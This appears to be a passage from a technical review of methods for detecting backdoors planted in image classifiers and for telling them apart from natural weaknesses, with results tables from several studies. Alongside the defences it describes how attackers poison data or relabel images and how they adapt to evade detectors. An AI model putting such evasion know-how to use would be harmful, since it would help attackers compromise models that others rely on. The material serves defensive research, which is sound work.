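Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, compared SCAn with their own test, which uses pixels instead of activations. They first train a very small network for 20 passes, which can learn a simple, fixed trigger but is poor at recognising ordinary objects. For each class, they treat the 20 images that this network classifies correctly with the most confidence as suspects, and the images with the lowest scores as probably clean.

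The method then finds the pixel that most affects the network's decision on the suspects, using the gradient of the margin between the class's score and the next-highest score. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares that pixel's importance in the suspects and in the probably clean images by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A p-value below 0.01 marks the class as possibly poisoned. More than 1% of clean classes may be marked, because the method chose the pixel for its importance in the suspects.

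A second check reduces these false alarms. The method builds a candidate trigger from pixels that are both influential and nearly constant across the suspected images, since a fixed trigger varies little from image to image. It adds this pattern to images from other classes and stops suspecting the class if too few of them are then classified as belonging to it. Aseervatham and colleagues do not use this step to identify source classes, but a defender could record the results separately for each class.

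The table gives each method's average F1 score, in percent, for finding the poisoned images. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged images that are poisoned and the share of poisoned images that the method flags. ABL was described earlier. AGPD, like SCAn, needs ten clean images per class.

| Attack and dataset | SCAn | Variance-based | ABL | AGPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, opaque trigger, CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 81.0 | 91.6 |
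| All-to-one, opaque trigger, Tiny-ImageNet | 97.4 | 99.0 | 92.3 | 73.9 |
| All-to-all, opaque trigger, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 93.6 | 55.8 | 84.9 |
| All-to-all, opaque trigger, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.0 | 66.5 | 43.5 | 33.9 |
| All-to-all, 10% opacity, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 14.1 | 70.7 |
| All-to-all, 10% opacity, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 20.8 |

SCAn did very well against attacks with one target class but failed completely when every class was a target. Aseervatham and colleagues suggest that it can't detect an attack on half the classes or more. But the attacks differed in more than the number of targets. In the all-to-one attacks, poisoned images made up about half of the images labelled as the target class on CIFAR-10 and about 96% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with about a tenth of each class in the all-to-all attacks. The all-to-all attacks also put the trigger in a different position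 for each class, so the results do not show how the variance-based test would handle a single trigger shared by many targets.

### Inferring both classes from input gradients

In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) developed a method that infers both the target and the source class without clean images. It uses the input gradient, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's pixels. They argue that the units responding to a trigger have unusually large weights, so the gradient should be large at the trigger's pixels when the trigger activates these units.

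They model the gradients of images in the target class as

z = θμ + g,

where μ is the trigger's signal, θ is 1 for the poisoned share ε of the images and 0 for the rest, and g is random noise with mean zero and variance η. The average of zzᵀ is then

εμμᵀ + ηI.

The matrix's largest eigenvalue is ε‖μ‖² + η, in the direction of μ, and every other eigenvalue is η. The top eigenvector therefore recovers the trigger's signal even though each gradient is noisy. The calculation is similar to the one for spectral signatures, but it produces a pattern of pixels that a person can look at.

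To find the target class, the method projects each image's gradient onto the top direction for its class and fits two groups to the resulting values. In a clean class, both groups lie near zero and largely overlap, while in the target class, the poisoned images form a group away from zero. The method measures how far apart the two groups are using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values in one group would have to move to match the other. It then picks the class with the largest distance.

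To find the source class, the method recomputes the gradients of the suspected images, using a different class as the label in the loss each time. The average projection onto the trigger's signal should be largest for the true source. Changing a triggered automobile's prediction from "truck" to "automobile" mainly requires undoing the trigger, whereas changing it to "cat" also requires changing what the object looks like. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that perturbing triggered images often returns their predictions to the true class.

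Chan and Ong tested nine class pairs on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of trigger, a single dot and a picture blended in at 20% opacity. The method identified both classes correctly in all 18 experiments. But each attack had only one source class, and picking the largest distance always selects a class, even in clean data. To detect whether data is poisoned, Chan and Ong suggest a threshold based on the average distance of the other classes.

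### How close the two groups can be

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) measured how far a trigger moves each class's activations in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning and class 0, "airplane", as the target. In the table, "spread" is the typical distance of a class's images from their own mean, and "distance" is measured from the mean of clean airplanes.

| Class | Spread, clean | Spread, triggered | Distance, clean | Distance, triggered | Ratio of distances |
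|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 1.8 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Bird | 2.5 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Cat | 2.6 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Deer | 2.3 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Dog | 2.4 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Frog | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Horse | 2.0 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Ship | 1.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Truck | 1.9 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

The triggered images were more tightly grouped than the clean ones in every class, which should help a clustering method. But the mean of each triggered group was only 1.1 to 1.8 from the airplane mean, closer than a typical clean airplane, since clean airplanes had a spread of 2.2. The triggered images may still be separable from the clean airplanes if the trigger always shifts the activations in the same direction.

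Granziol attributes this to neural collapse, the tendency of a network with almost no training errors to give all images with the same label nearly the same final activations. A network that fits the poisoned labels more completely may keep less information in its last layer about the images' original classes, which would make the source class harder to infer as well. Airplanes with the trigger were 1.9 from the clean airplane mean, slightly farther than the triggered images of any other class, so the distance probably reflects the trigger more than the original object.

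Input gradients may have a similar weakness. Granziol analysed kernel regression, a simpler method that can serve as an exact model of very wide networks. Let r be the distance between a triggered test image and the poisoned training images, ℓ the distance over which the model treats two images as similar, and Δf the change in score that the poison causes. The squared size of the gradient produced by the poison is

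(r²/ℓ⁴) · (Δf)².

When r is already much smaller than ℓ, reducing it tenfold makes this signal in the gradients about a hundred times weaker but hardly changes Δf, so the attack still works. In experiments with deep networks, attacks also began to succeed at poisoning rates too low for the trigger to be visible in the loss's main direction of curvature. Chan and Ong's method looks for a closely related direction, so it may miss some effective attacks at low poisoning rates.

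### How classes use a network's units

Other statistics describe how much of the network each class uses. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, compare this between clean and poisoned classes of traffic signs. They replace every positive activation with 1 and every other activation with 0, so that each image produces a pattern of ones and zeros, called a state. If q_i is the share of the observed states that have pattern i and n is the number of possible patterns, one measure of use is

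η = −Σ_i q_i log₂ q_i / log₂ n.

For example, three units have eight possible states. If a class's images produce only two of them, equally often, the sum is 1 bit out of a possible 3, and the class's use of these units is 33%.

The report describes four ResNet101 networks with 17 classes each: one clean, one with one trigger and two with two triggers. All three poisoned networks had some values between 16% and 18% and between 29.5% and 31.5%, while the clean network had none in either range. These values came from the networks' early layers. *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* (2022), which describes the same comparison, specifies that it used clean images, so the measurement does not require the trigger. However, the networks had learned different traffic signs, and one clean network is not enough to tell how much the values normally vary.

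In one class, use of the earliest units was about 10 percentage points lower for images with the trigger, an Instagram filter, than for images without it. Reese and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter reducing the range of colours. But a clean network might respond to filtered images in the same way, so the drop may come from the filter instead of the backdoor. The comparison also requires triggered images, and identifying the patterns depended on visual inspection. The measurements took an average of 24 minutes per network and up to 141 gigabytes of memory.

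### When the groups do not separate

All the clustering methods assume that triggered and untriggered images with the same label have distinguishable activations. This assumption holds less well even for some ordinary attacks. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where the two groups do not separate well. Single-pixel triggers were also among the hardest cases for spectral signatures.

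Clean classes can cause the opposite problem by looking like two groups. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to sets of only clean images and to sets that also included images with natural backdoor patterns. The silhouette scores of the two kinds of set overlapped heavily, and many of the highest came from the clean sets, so no threshold could have separated them.

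Qi et al. (2023) showed that an attacker can also adapt to these defences by removing the difference between groups that the defences rely on. Finding only one group is therefore not good evidence that a class is clean.

### Attacks that change only the labels

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, examined an attack called FLIP, which plants a backdoor without adding the trigger to any training image. FLIP relabels some of the clean images so that a network trained on them develops much like one trained on triggered images. Changing 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels made a network classify 99.7% of truck images overlaid with a faint wavy pattern as deer.

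The poisoned images came from more than one class and received more than one new label. For the pair (truck, deer), of the 1,500 relabelled images, 1,297 were trucks and 1,209 were relabelled "deer". For (dog, cat), 1,416 were dogs and 1,499 were relabelled "cat". The most common source class and new label matched the attacker's pair, but the attack does not guarantee this. A defender who removed only the trucks labelled "deer" would have missed some of the poisoned images.

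Dey and Islam investigated whether detectors perform poorly on this attack because of the statistic they calculate or the activations they use. They applied the same tests to activations from four networks. One was trained on the poisoned labels, and another of the same design was trained on the correct labels as a control. The other two were versions of DINOv2, a public network trained on other images without labels.

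One test counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. On (dog, cat), it separated changed labels from correct ones with an AUC of only 0.546 using the poisoned network's activations, compared with 0.967 using the smaller DINOv2 network's and 0.995 using the control's. The control had the same design as the poisoned network, so the low AUC came from learning the poisoned labels, which eventually makes a network represent the dogs labelled "cat" like cats.

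Another test compares image i with the average activations μ_c of each class:

p(i) = max_c (f_i · μ_c) − f_i · μ_y,

where f_i is the image's activations and y is its given label. A high value means that the image resembles another class more than its own. Dey and Islam improved the averages by recomputing them without the 20% of images farthest from the first estimate. The table compares this test with three methods that use the poisoned network, including SPECTRE, a more robust version of spectral signatures. It shows how many correctly labelled images each method deleted in order to catch 90% of the changed labels.

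| Method | Activations | (truck, deer) | (dog, cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Poisoned network | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned network | 11,145 | Never reached 90% |
| SPECTRE | Poisoned network | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
| Comparison with class averages | DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |

The large losses came partly from not knowing the target class, because the three methods that used the poisoned network had to delete images from every class. When Dey and Islam looked only at images labelled "cat", activation clustering separated those with changed labels from the rest with an AUC of 0.903, so the two groups were still partly separate in the poisoned network. SPECTRE also became much more efficient when given the target class, but its scores are not comparable between classes. When they deleted the 2,728 highest-scoring images overall, 2,372 came from classes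 other than "cat", even though "cat" contained all but one of the changed labels. A defender who chose the class with the most high scores could therefore have named the wrong target.

With DINOv2, the AUC for activation clustering on the same "cat" images fell from 0.903 to 0.122. Activation clustering depends on structure that the poisoned network creates when it learns the backdoor, and DINOv2 has not learned the backdoor. An outside network therefore helps only tests that compare an image with its label.

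Dey and Islam also retrained the classifier after each defence. For (truck, deer), removing 2,981 images with the class-average test reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE reduced it to 1.0% but removed 10,000 images. For (dog, cat), the success rate was 24.3% after the class-average test and 51.3% after SPECTRE, compared with 6.1% for a network trained on correct labels.

Dey and Islam suggest a way to predict such differences between class pairs. For each pair, they count the source images that could take the target label without having a different label from most of their neighbours. The count was zero for (truck, deer) and 72, 82 and 265 for the other three pairs they attacked. About 24% of the attack's success remained for each of those three pairs, so the count predicted whether any would remain but not how much. Even that conclusion is tentative, because 29 of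 the 90 CIFAR-10 pairs have a count of zero and they attacked only one of them.

An attacker who knows the class-average test can avoid it by choosing labels that produce low scores. On (dog, cat), the test then found only 1.4% of the changed labels, while the neighbour test found 58.5% of them. The neighbour test is also harder to avoid. With equally strict limits, the attacker could change only 5 labels without exceeding the neighbour test's limit, compared with 579 for the class-average test.

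The audit scores images but does not name the affected classes. The class that gives the maximum in p(i) is the one the image most resembles. A defender could count these classes and the given labels among the suspicious images to infer the likely pair of affected classes, but Dey and Islam did not test this. Their results cover only one dataset, one kind of classifier and one working trigger. DINOv2 already recognises CIFAR-10's objects well, but it may be much less useful for medical scans or satellite images.

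## Telling planted weaknesses from natural ones

A small mask, a large margin or a second cluster of activations shows that a class is unusual, but not that anyone attacked it, because clean models also have classes that are easy to reach. A defender who can't tell planted weaknesses from natural ones may reject a good model or name the wrong class in a poisoned one.

### Why an unattacked class can look suspicious

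Some natural weaknesses arise because two classes look alike. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet model that classifies 78% of hummingbird images as juncos, another small bird, when a 25 by 25 pixel patch covers one corner. The patch resembles a junco's eye and beak. In a clean TrojAI model, two of the traffic signs were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol, and a patch resembling that symbol made the model classify one sign as the other. Neural Cleanse reported this model as poisoned, as did ABS, a scanner that uses the behaviour of internal units to choose likely target classes before it searches for a trigger.

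Yang and colleagues point out that a class may also reach an extreme detection statistic without any trigger, because its intrinsic features are strong enough to make it easy to tell from all the others. This causes a false alarm in a clean model and can hide the attack in a poisoned one, since the attacked class "truck" is no longer an outlier if "frog" has an equally large margin.

Other natural backdoors have no obvious connection with what the classes look like. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* examined 56 models downloaded from the internet, most of them image classifiers. It found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model, and attributed them mainly to the composition of the training data. One patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made a model assign 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single class. By comparison,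 a planted trigger in another ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the image. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315.

Limiting the search to small patterns is not enough to tell planted weaknesses from natural ones. In the second round of TrojAI, the planted polygon triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. Liu and colleagues found that when ABS searched for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. With a lower limit, it raised fewer false alarms but missed large triggers.

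From the third round, the organisers trained models on adversarial examples with their correct labels (adversarial training) to suppress natural triggers. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the level of adversarial training in clean models sometimes correlated with the false alarms that remained. The programme eventually dealt with these false alarms using statistical techniques and patch attacks that probed models for natural weaknesses.

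### Class distance

Tao, Liu and colleagues, in *Model Orthogonalization*, measure how easily a model confuses two classes by the smallest change that moves one to the other. If T is a transformation that makes the model classify images of class a as class b, the class distance from a to b is

‖a → b‖ = min over T of E‖T(x) − x‖,

where E is the average over images x of class a. For a fixed patch, they estimate this distance by the size of the smallest patch that a trigger search can find. The size of the smallest perturbation that PT-RED finds for a class pair is also an estimate of a class distance.

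The distance usually depends on the direction. If trucks lie closer to the boundary between the two classes than automobiles do, turning trucks into automobiles takes a smaller change than the reverse.

Class distances don't always match human judgement. In a normally trained ImageNet model, the distance from turtle to bird was 615, compared with 1,058 from dog to cat. These distances are trigger sizes summed over the three colour channels, so 615 corresponds to a patch of only about 14 by 14 pixels. The triggers recovered from three poisoned ImageNet models had sizes between about 700 and 900, which is between the two natural distances, so no size threshold would have separated planted triggers from natural ones.

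Tao and colleagues also developed MOTH, a method that increases class distances. For a pair of classes, it finds the smallest patches that make the model mistake each class for the other, adds them to correctly labelled images and trains the model to ignore them. It then moves to the pair that seems likely to improve most. Across five datasets, average class distances rose by 178% and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. False alarms from one scanner fell by about 80%.

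Some distances increased much more than others. In a CIFAR-10 model, the distance from bird to horse rose from 37 to 61 within 38 training steps, while that between deer and horse hardly changed. This suggests that some small distances come from shortcuts that a model can unlearn, while others reflect a real resemblance. The size of the increase doesn't distinguish planted backdoors from natural shortcuts, because a model can unlearn both.

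### Natural backdoors that change the whole image

Patch size is a poor measure for warping, photo filters and other triggers that change almost every pixel. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead defines class distance as the mean squared difference between the original and altered images' internal features in a separate, pretrained network. To find a natural backdoor of this kind, the method converts an image into features, learns a transformation of them that changes the model's prediction, and converts the result back into an image.

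A slight change of colour tone made a normally trained ImageNet model classify 96% of fish images as birds. The altered images had colours similar to the bird photographs, so the model may have relied too heavily on colour. Photo-filter triggers planted in two poisoned models changed the features by a similar or larger amount.

Tao and colleagues used models from the TrojAI competition to test whether such weaknesses cause false alarms. In the fourth round, the leading scanner wrongly flagged 14 clean models as poisoned, even though the organisers had used adversarial training. Tao and colleagues trained these 14 models to resist the transformations that DECK found. The scanner then flagged none of them, and its detection of poisoned models did not change. The 14 models' accuracy fell by only 0.1% on average.

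The experiment supports the view that small class distances caused the false alarms, but a defender could not use it to test an unknown model. Tao and colleagues already knew that the 14 models were clean, and the same training also removes planted backdoors. On poisoned models with six kinds of whole-image trigger, it reduced the average attack success rate from 99.1% to 1.9%, so a defender who applied it before scanning might erase the evidence. Tao and colleagues suggest that developers apply the training before they publish a model, so that a later attack would leave one unusually small distance.

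### Comparing a trigger with the classes' own differences

EX-RAY is designed to distinguish planted weaknesses from natural ones without retraining the model. It takes a trigger that another scanner has recovered and compares the features the trigger changes with the features that normally separate the source and target classes. If the two sets are largely the same, it classifies the trigger as natural.

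To find the features that separate two classes, EX-RAY swaps activations between images. Let a_s and a_t be the activations of a source and a target image at a late layer, and let h be the rest of the network. EX-RAY looks for a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, that satisfies both

h(M · a_t + (1 − M) · a_s) = t

and

h(M · a_s + (1 − M) · a_t) = s.

The first condition is that copying the selected features from the target image into the source image makes the model assign the source image to class t. The second is that the reverse swap also works, which matters because a trigger may work by suppressing the source class's features instead of adding the target's. Among the masks that satisfy both conditions, EX-RAY searches for the one with the smallest sum.

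It computes one mask, M₁, from ordinary images of the two classes. It computes a second mask, M₂, from source images with and without the recovered trigger. It judges the trigger natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the layer has five features.

| Mask | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
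| Hummingbird and junco | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trigger A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Trigger B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Each mask has a sum of 2. Trigger A's overlap with the first mask is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, or 85% of that sum, so it mostly changes the features that separate the two birds. Trigger B's overlap is 0.2, or 10%, which suggests that somebody planted it. Because the searches are imperfect, EX-RAY also classifies a trigger as natural if each mask works in place of the other in at least 80% of the swaps.

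In 2021, Liu and colleagues added this test, EX-RAY, to ABS and applied it to three rounds of TrojAI models. They let ABS search for large triggers so that it would miss few real ones. The arrows show the number of models flagged before and after adding EX-RAY.

| Round and trigger | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Second, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
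| Second, filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
| Third, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| Third, filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| Fourth, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| Fourth, filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |

EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms, but it also dismissed between 15% and 30% of the correct detections. The combined method ranked first on the competition's leaderboard in the second and fourth rounds. These results are per model, so they do not show how often the scanner found the right class pair.

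In one poisoned model, EX-RAY wrongly classified the planted trigger, a red polygon, as natural because it used the same feature that distinguished the source and target signs, which differed mainly in having red or white borders. In a clean model, two signs were so similar that almost any small disturbance could change the model's prediction from one to the other. The recovered trigger did not resemble the difference between the signs, so EX-RAY wrongly classified it as planted.

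An attacker can exploit the overlap. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with a penalty that made the activations of triggered images resemble those of the target class. The test could then detect the backdoor only by also flagging 20% of clean models at a moderate penalty and 65% at a strong one. The strong penalty lowered the poisoned model's accuracy to 82%, from 89% at the weakest setting.

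Whether a weakness is planted or natural also affects repair. Liu and colleagues trained five clean and five poisoned models to ignore the triggers that a scanner had found, then scanned the models again. The average trigger size rose from 19 to 97 for planted backdoors, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy, 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.0 for the poisoned ones.

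### Removing a class's own features from the search

Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which Yang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, changes the search instead of judging its result. When the defender tests whether "truck" is a target, CSO steers the search away from the features of ordinary trucks. If the model still strongly favours "truck", a trigger may be the reason.

The idea is exact in the simplified linear model introduced earlier. For an unattacked class k, the weight vector is a weighted sum of its clean training images x_i:

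w_k = Σ_i γ_i x_i, with γ_i ≥ 0.

The target class t also has a contribution from a triggered source image b:

w_t = Σ_i γ_i x_i + αb, with α > 0.

A simple detector finds the highest score that each class can reach with an input y of length 1:

l_k = max over ‖y‖ = 1 of w_k · y.

The best input has the same direction as the weight vector w_k, so l_k is the length of w_k. A class with strong intrinsic features can have a longer weight vector than the target class does, and so a higher score.

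CSO adds the condition that y must be at right angles to every clean training image of the class being tested, so x_i · y = 0 for all i. For an unattacked class,

w_k · y = Σ_i γ_i (x_i · y) = 0.

For the target, the same terms vanish and only the poisoned part is left:

w_t · y = αb · y.

Let b_⊥ be the part of αb at right angles to all the clean target images. The highest score is then ‖b_⊥‖, which is above zero unless the triggered image is a combination of clean target images.

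Suppose images have three coordinates. Clean trucks lie along the first, clean automobiles along the second, and the trigger adds 2 to the third. A triggered automobile is b = (0, 1, 2). Let the automobile weights be 4 · (0, 1, 0) and the truck weights 3 · (1, 0, 0) + b. The model then gives the triggered automobile a truck score of 5 and an automobile score of 4, so the backdoor works.

| Class tested | Weight vector | Highest score | Directions CSO allows | Highest score with CSO |
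|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | (0, 4, 0) | 4.0 | (y₁, 0, y₃) | 0 |
| Truck | (3, 1, 2) | √14 ≈ 3.7 | (0, y₂, y₃) | √5 ≈ 2.2 |

Without CSO, "automobile" has the higher score, so the detector would flag the wrong class. With CSO, only "truck" has a score above zero. The input that reaches this score points in the direction (0, 1, 2), the same direction as the triggered automobile.

A defender can't apply the exact condition to real photographs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class but only 3,072 numbers per image, so a class's images would normally cover every possible direction, leaving none to search. The defender also has only a few of those images. CSO therefore works with the network's activations and uses a penalty instead of a strict condition.

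### The mask and the penalty

CSO first estimates which activations represent the intrinsic features of each class. Let a(x) be the activations at the last convolutional layer and h the rest of the network. For class k, the defender takes about ten clean images x_i and finds a mask v_k, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises

Σ_i [ℓ(k, h(v_k · a(x_i))) − ℓ(k, h((1 − v_k) · a(x_i)))].

The loss ℓ is small when the model recognises class k. The first term favours a mask whose selected activations are enough for the model to recognise a truck. The second favours a mask whose excluded activations are not enough on their own. This mask describes a single class, whereas EX-RAY's describes the difference between two classes.

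The penalty measures how closely an input's activations resemble those features:

C_t(x) = (1/n) Σ_i max(0, cos(a(x), v_t · a(x_i))).

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the masked truck activations point along (1, 0), an input with activations (3, 4) has a cosine and a penalty of 0.6. An input with activations (0, 5) has no penalty, and neither does one with (−3, 4), because the formula replaces negative cosines with zero. Without this rule, the search could reduce its penalty by moving away from truck features instead of looking for a trigger.

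The defender adds the penalty to an existing detector's search and leaves the rest of the detector as it was. For MMBD, the search minimises

−[z_t(x) − max_{k≠t} z_k(x)] + λC_t(x),

where z_k is the score for class k and λ sets the penalty's weight. Yang and colleagues used λ = 400, so an increase of 0.1 in the penalty cancels out 40 points of margin. The detection statistic is still the largest margin, without the penalty. CSO should reduce this margin more for unattacked classes than for the target.

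For Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, the penalty applies to each clean image after the search has added its candidate trigger. Neural Cleanse still uses the size of the mask as its detection statistic, and PT-RED still uses the size of the perturbation. CSO should make the patterns for unattacked classes larger, because the search can no longer freely use the target class's own features. The penalty's weight was 0.01 for Neural Cleanse and 0.1 for PT-RED. Adding CSO improved detection in most of the researchers' tests against ordinary attacks.

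### Are triggers separate from the class's own features?

CSO depends on triggered images having features that differ from those of the target class. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring the average cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero, between different images and the masked features of clean target images. The values below come from a late layer of CIFAR-10 models.

| Attack | Source images with trigger | Source images without trigger | Clean target images |
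|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Chessboard | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Single pixel | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Blended patch | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| WaNet | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Label-consistent | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Input-aware | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| BPP | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

For the first six attacks, the trigger made the model predict the target class without making the image's features more like that class. This assumption holds much less well for the input-aware and BPP attacks, whose triggers more than doubled the feature overlap. High overlap is not the only obstacle to detection, because MMBD with CSO detected the one-to-one version of WaNet least often on CIFAR-10, even though WaNet's overlap was low.

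Yang and colleagues then designed an attack to violate the assumption. They chose "dog" as the target class and took the trigger from a picture of a dog's face. For each poisoned image, they cut a random 8-by-8-pixel patch from the face and blended it into an image of another class. The table shows the results for MMBD with CSO as the blending became stronger. A detection counted only if the method also named the right target.

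| Blend strength | Overlap with dog features | Attack success | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 88.3% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 90.4% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 97.2% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 98.8% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 99.9% | 96% |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 100.0% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 100.0% | 90% |

At the strongest setting, the triggered images overlapped with dog features almost as much as clean dogs did (0.67), but detection was still 90%. This may be because a dirty-label attack can leave a trace of the source class even when the trigger consists entirely of target features. In the linear model, if the trigger in the earlier example adds 2 to the truck coordinate, then b = (2, 1, 0) and the truck weights become (5, 1, 0). CSO removes the 5 but leaves the 1, which comes from the automobile under the trigger. The experiment covered only one target class, and at high blend strengths a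 person could see parts of the dog's face.

An attacker who controls the training process can also train the network to make the activations of triggered and clean images hard to distinguish, as the Bypass attack does. MMBD with CSO detected 40% of Bypass backdoors, while MMBD alone detected none.

### Sensitivity to settings

Yang and colleagues tried different CSO settings on CIFAR-10 against a one-to-one patch attack and its mixed-label version. They ran five trials on each of ten clean models and ten poisoned models per attack. The table gives the percentage of trials in which MMBD with CSO was correct.

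| Setting | Clean models | Patch | Patch, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: last convolutional layer, λ = 400, 10 images per class | 96 | 96 | 70 |
| 9th convolutional layer | 88 | 74 | 56 |
| 13th convolutional layer | 96 | 88 | 64 |
| λ = 100 | 84 | 70 | 44 |
| λ = 200 | 90 | 90 | 66 |
| λ = 800 | 90 | 96 | 68 |
| One mask for all classes | 98 | 88 | 36 |
| Negative cosines not set to zero | 96 | 70 | 32 |
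| 1 image per class | 70 | 84 | 44 |
| 5 images per class | 92 | 96 | 68 |

Later layers worked better, which fits the overlap measurements. For the single-pixel trigger, triggered images and clean target images overlapped with target features almost equally at the 5th layer (0.40 and 0.42), but differed widely at the 17th (0.27 and 0.71). Changing the penalty's weight made little difference above 200. With a weight of 100, the method did hardly better against either attack than MMBD without CSO, which had detection rates of 66% and 40%.

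Detecting the mixed-label attack depended most on using a separate mask for each class and on ignoring negative cosines. Mislabeled clean images had less effect. When 30% of the clean images were mislabeled, detection fell from 96% to 90% for the ordinary attack and from 70% to 66% for the mixed-label one.

### A hidden class inside a known one

CSO can also help detect the latent-class attack described earlier, in which a model learns an undeclared class as part of a known one. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (June 2026), Yang, Miller and Kesidis removed one CIFAR-10 class from the list of labels and relabelled all its training images as another class. They trained one model for each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes.

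The models assigned 93.4% of test images from the hidden class to the target. Their accuracy on the nine known classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models. On ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time, and accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 74.0% for clean models.

To detect the attack, the researchers look for an input that the model confidently assigns to a known class even though its activations resemble none of them. Their method, LC-CSO, therefore penalises the features of every known class, not just those of the suspected target. If μ_k is the average of the masked activations for class k, the penalty is

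C(x) = (1/K) Σ_k max(0, cos(a(x), μ_k)).

The search minimises C(x) + βH(x), where H(x) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Entropy is low when the model is confident in one class. The method runs the search from 64 random starting points, keeps the results that exceed a chosen confidence level, and selects the input with the lowest penalty. If that penalty is below a threshold, the method reports an attack on the input's predicted class.

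In the running example, the hidden class might be automobiles labelled "truck". A clean model should not confidently predict "truck" for an input whose features are far from those of every known class. The attacked model has also learned to recognise trucks by automobile features, so the search can find such an input.

The table gives the AUC for 90 attacked and 10 clean models on each dataset. As before, a detection counted only if the method identified the right target.

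| Dataset | LC-CSO | MMBD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

LC-CSO used 30 clean images per known class. On CIFAR-10, comparing the input with each clean image separately instead of with class averages reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.84. Removing the entropy term reduced it to 0.85, and multiplying β by 20 reduced it to 0.81.

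The method can also help identify the hidden class. When the researchers restricted the search to smoother images, the results often had recognisable features, such as the cross shape of an airplane, a cat's face or the triangular sails of a ship, though a person still has to interpret them.

The attacks were easy to detect in one respect, because they used every training image of the hidden class. On CIFAR-10, half the images with the target label therefore came from the wrong class. The results do not show how well LC-CSO would find a smaller hidden group. The experiments also did not test whether LC-CSO would mistake a legitimate part of a class for a hidden class. For example, if "truck" properly includes fire engines but the defender's 30 truck images include none, a model that correctly labels fire engines as trucks might appear to have a hidden class.

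### Limits on telling the two apart

Some backdoors may leave no difference for any of these tests to find. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in a large class of networks so that the backdoored and honest models have nearly the same statistical distribution. Even a defender with all the weights could do little better than guess whether a model has a backdoor. But the result concerns an attacker who controls the training, not one who only adds images to the data. The backdoor also differs from a typical trigger in that it lets the attacker find very different inputs that the model maps to unusually similar outputs.

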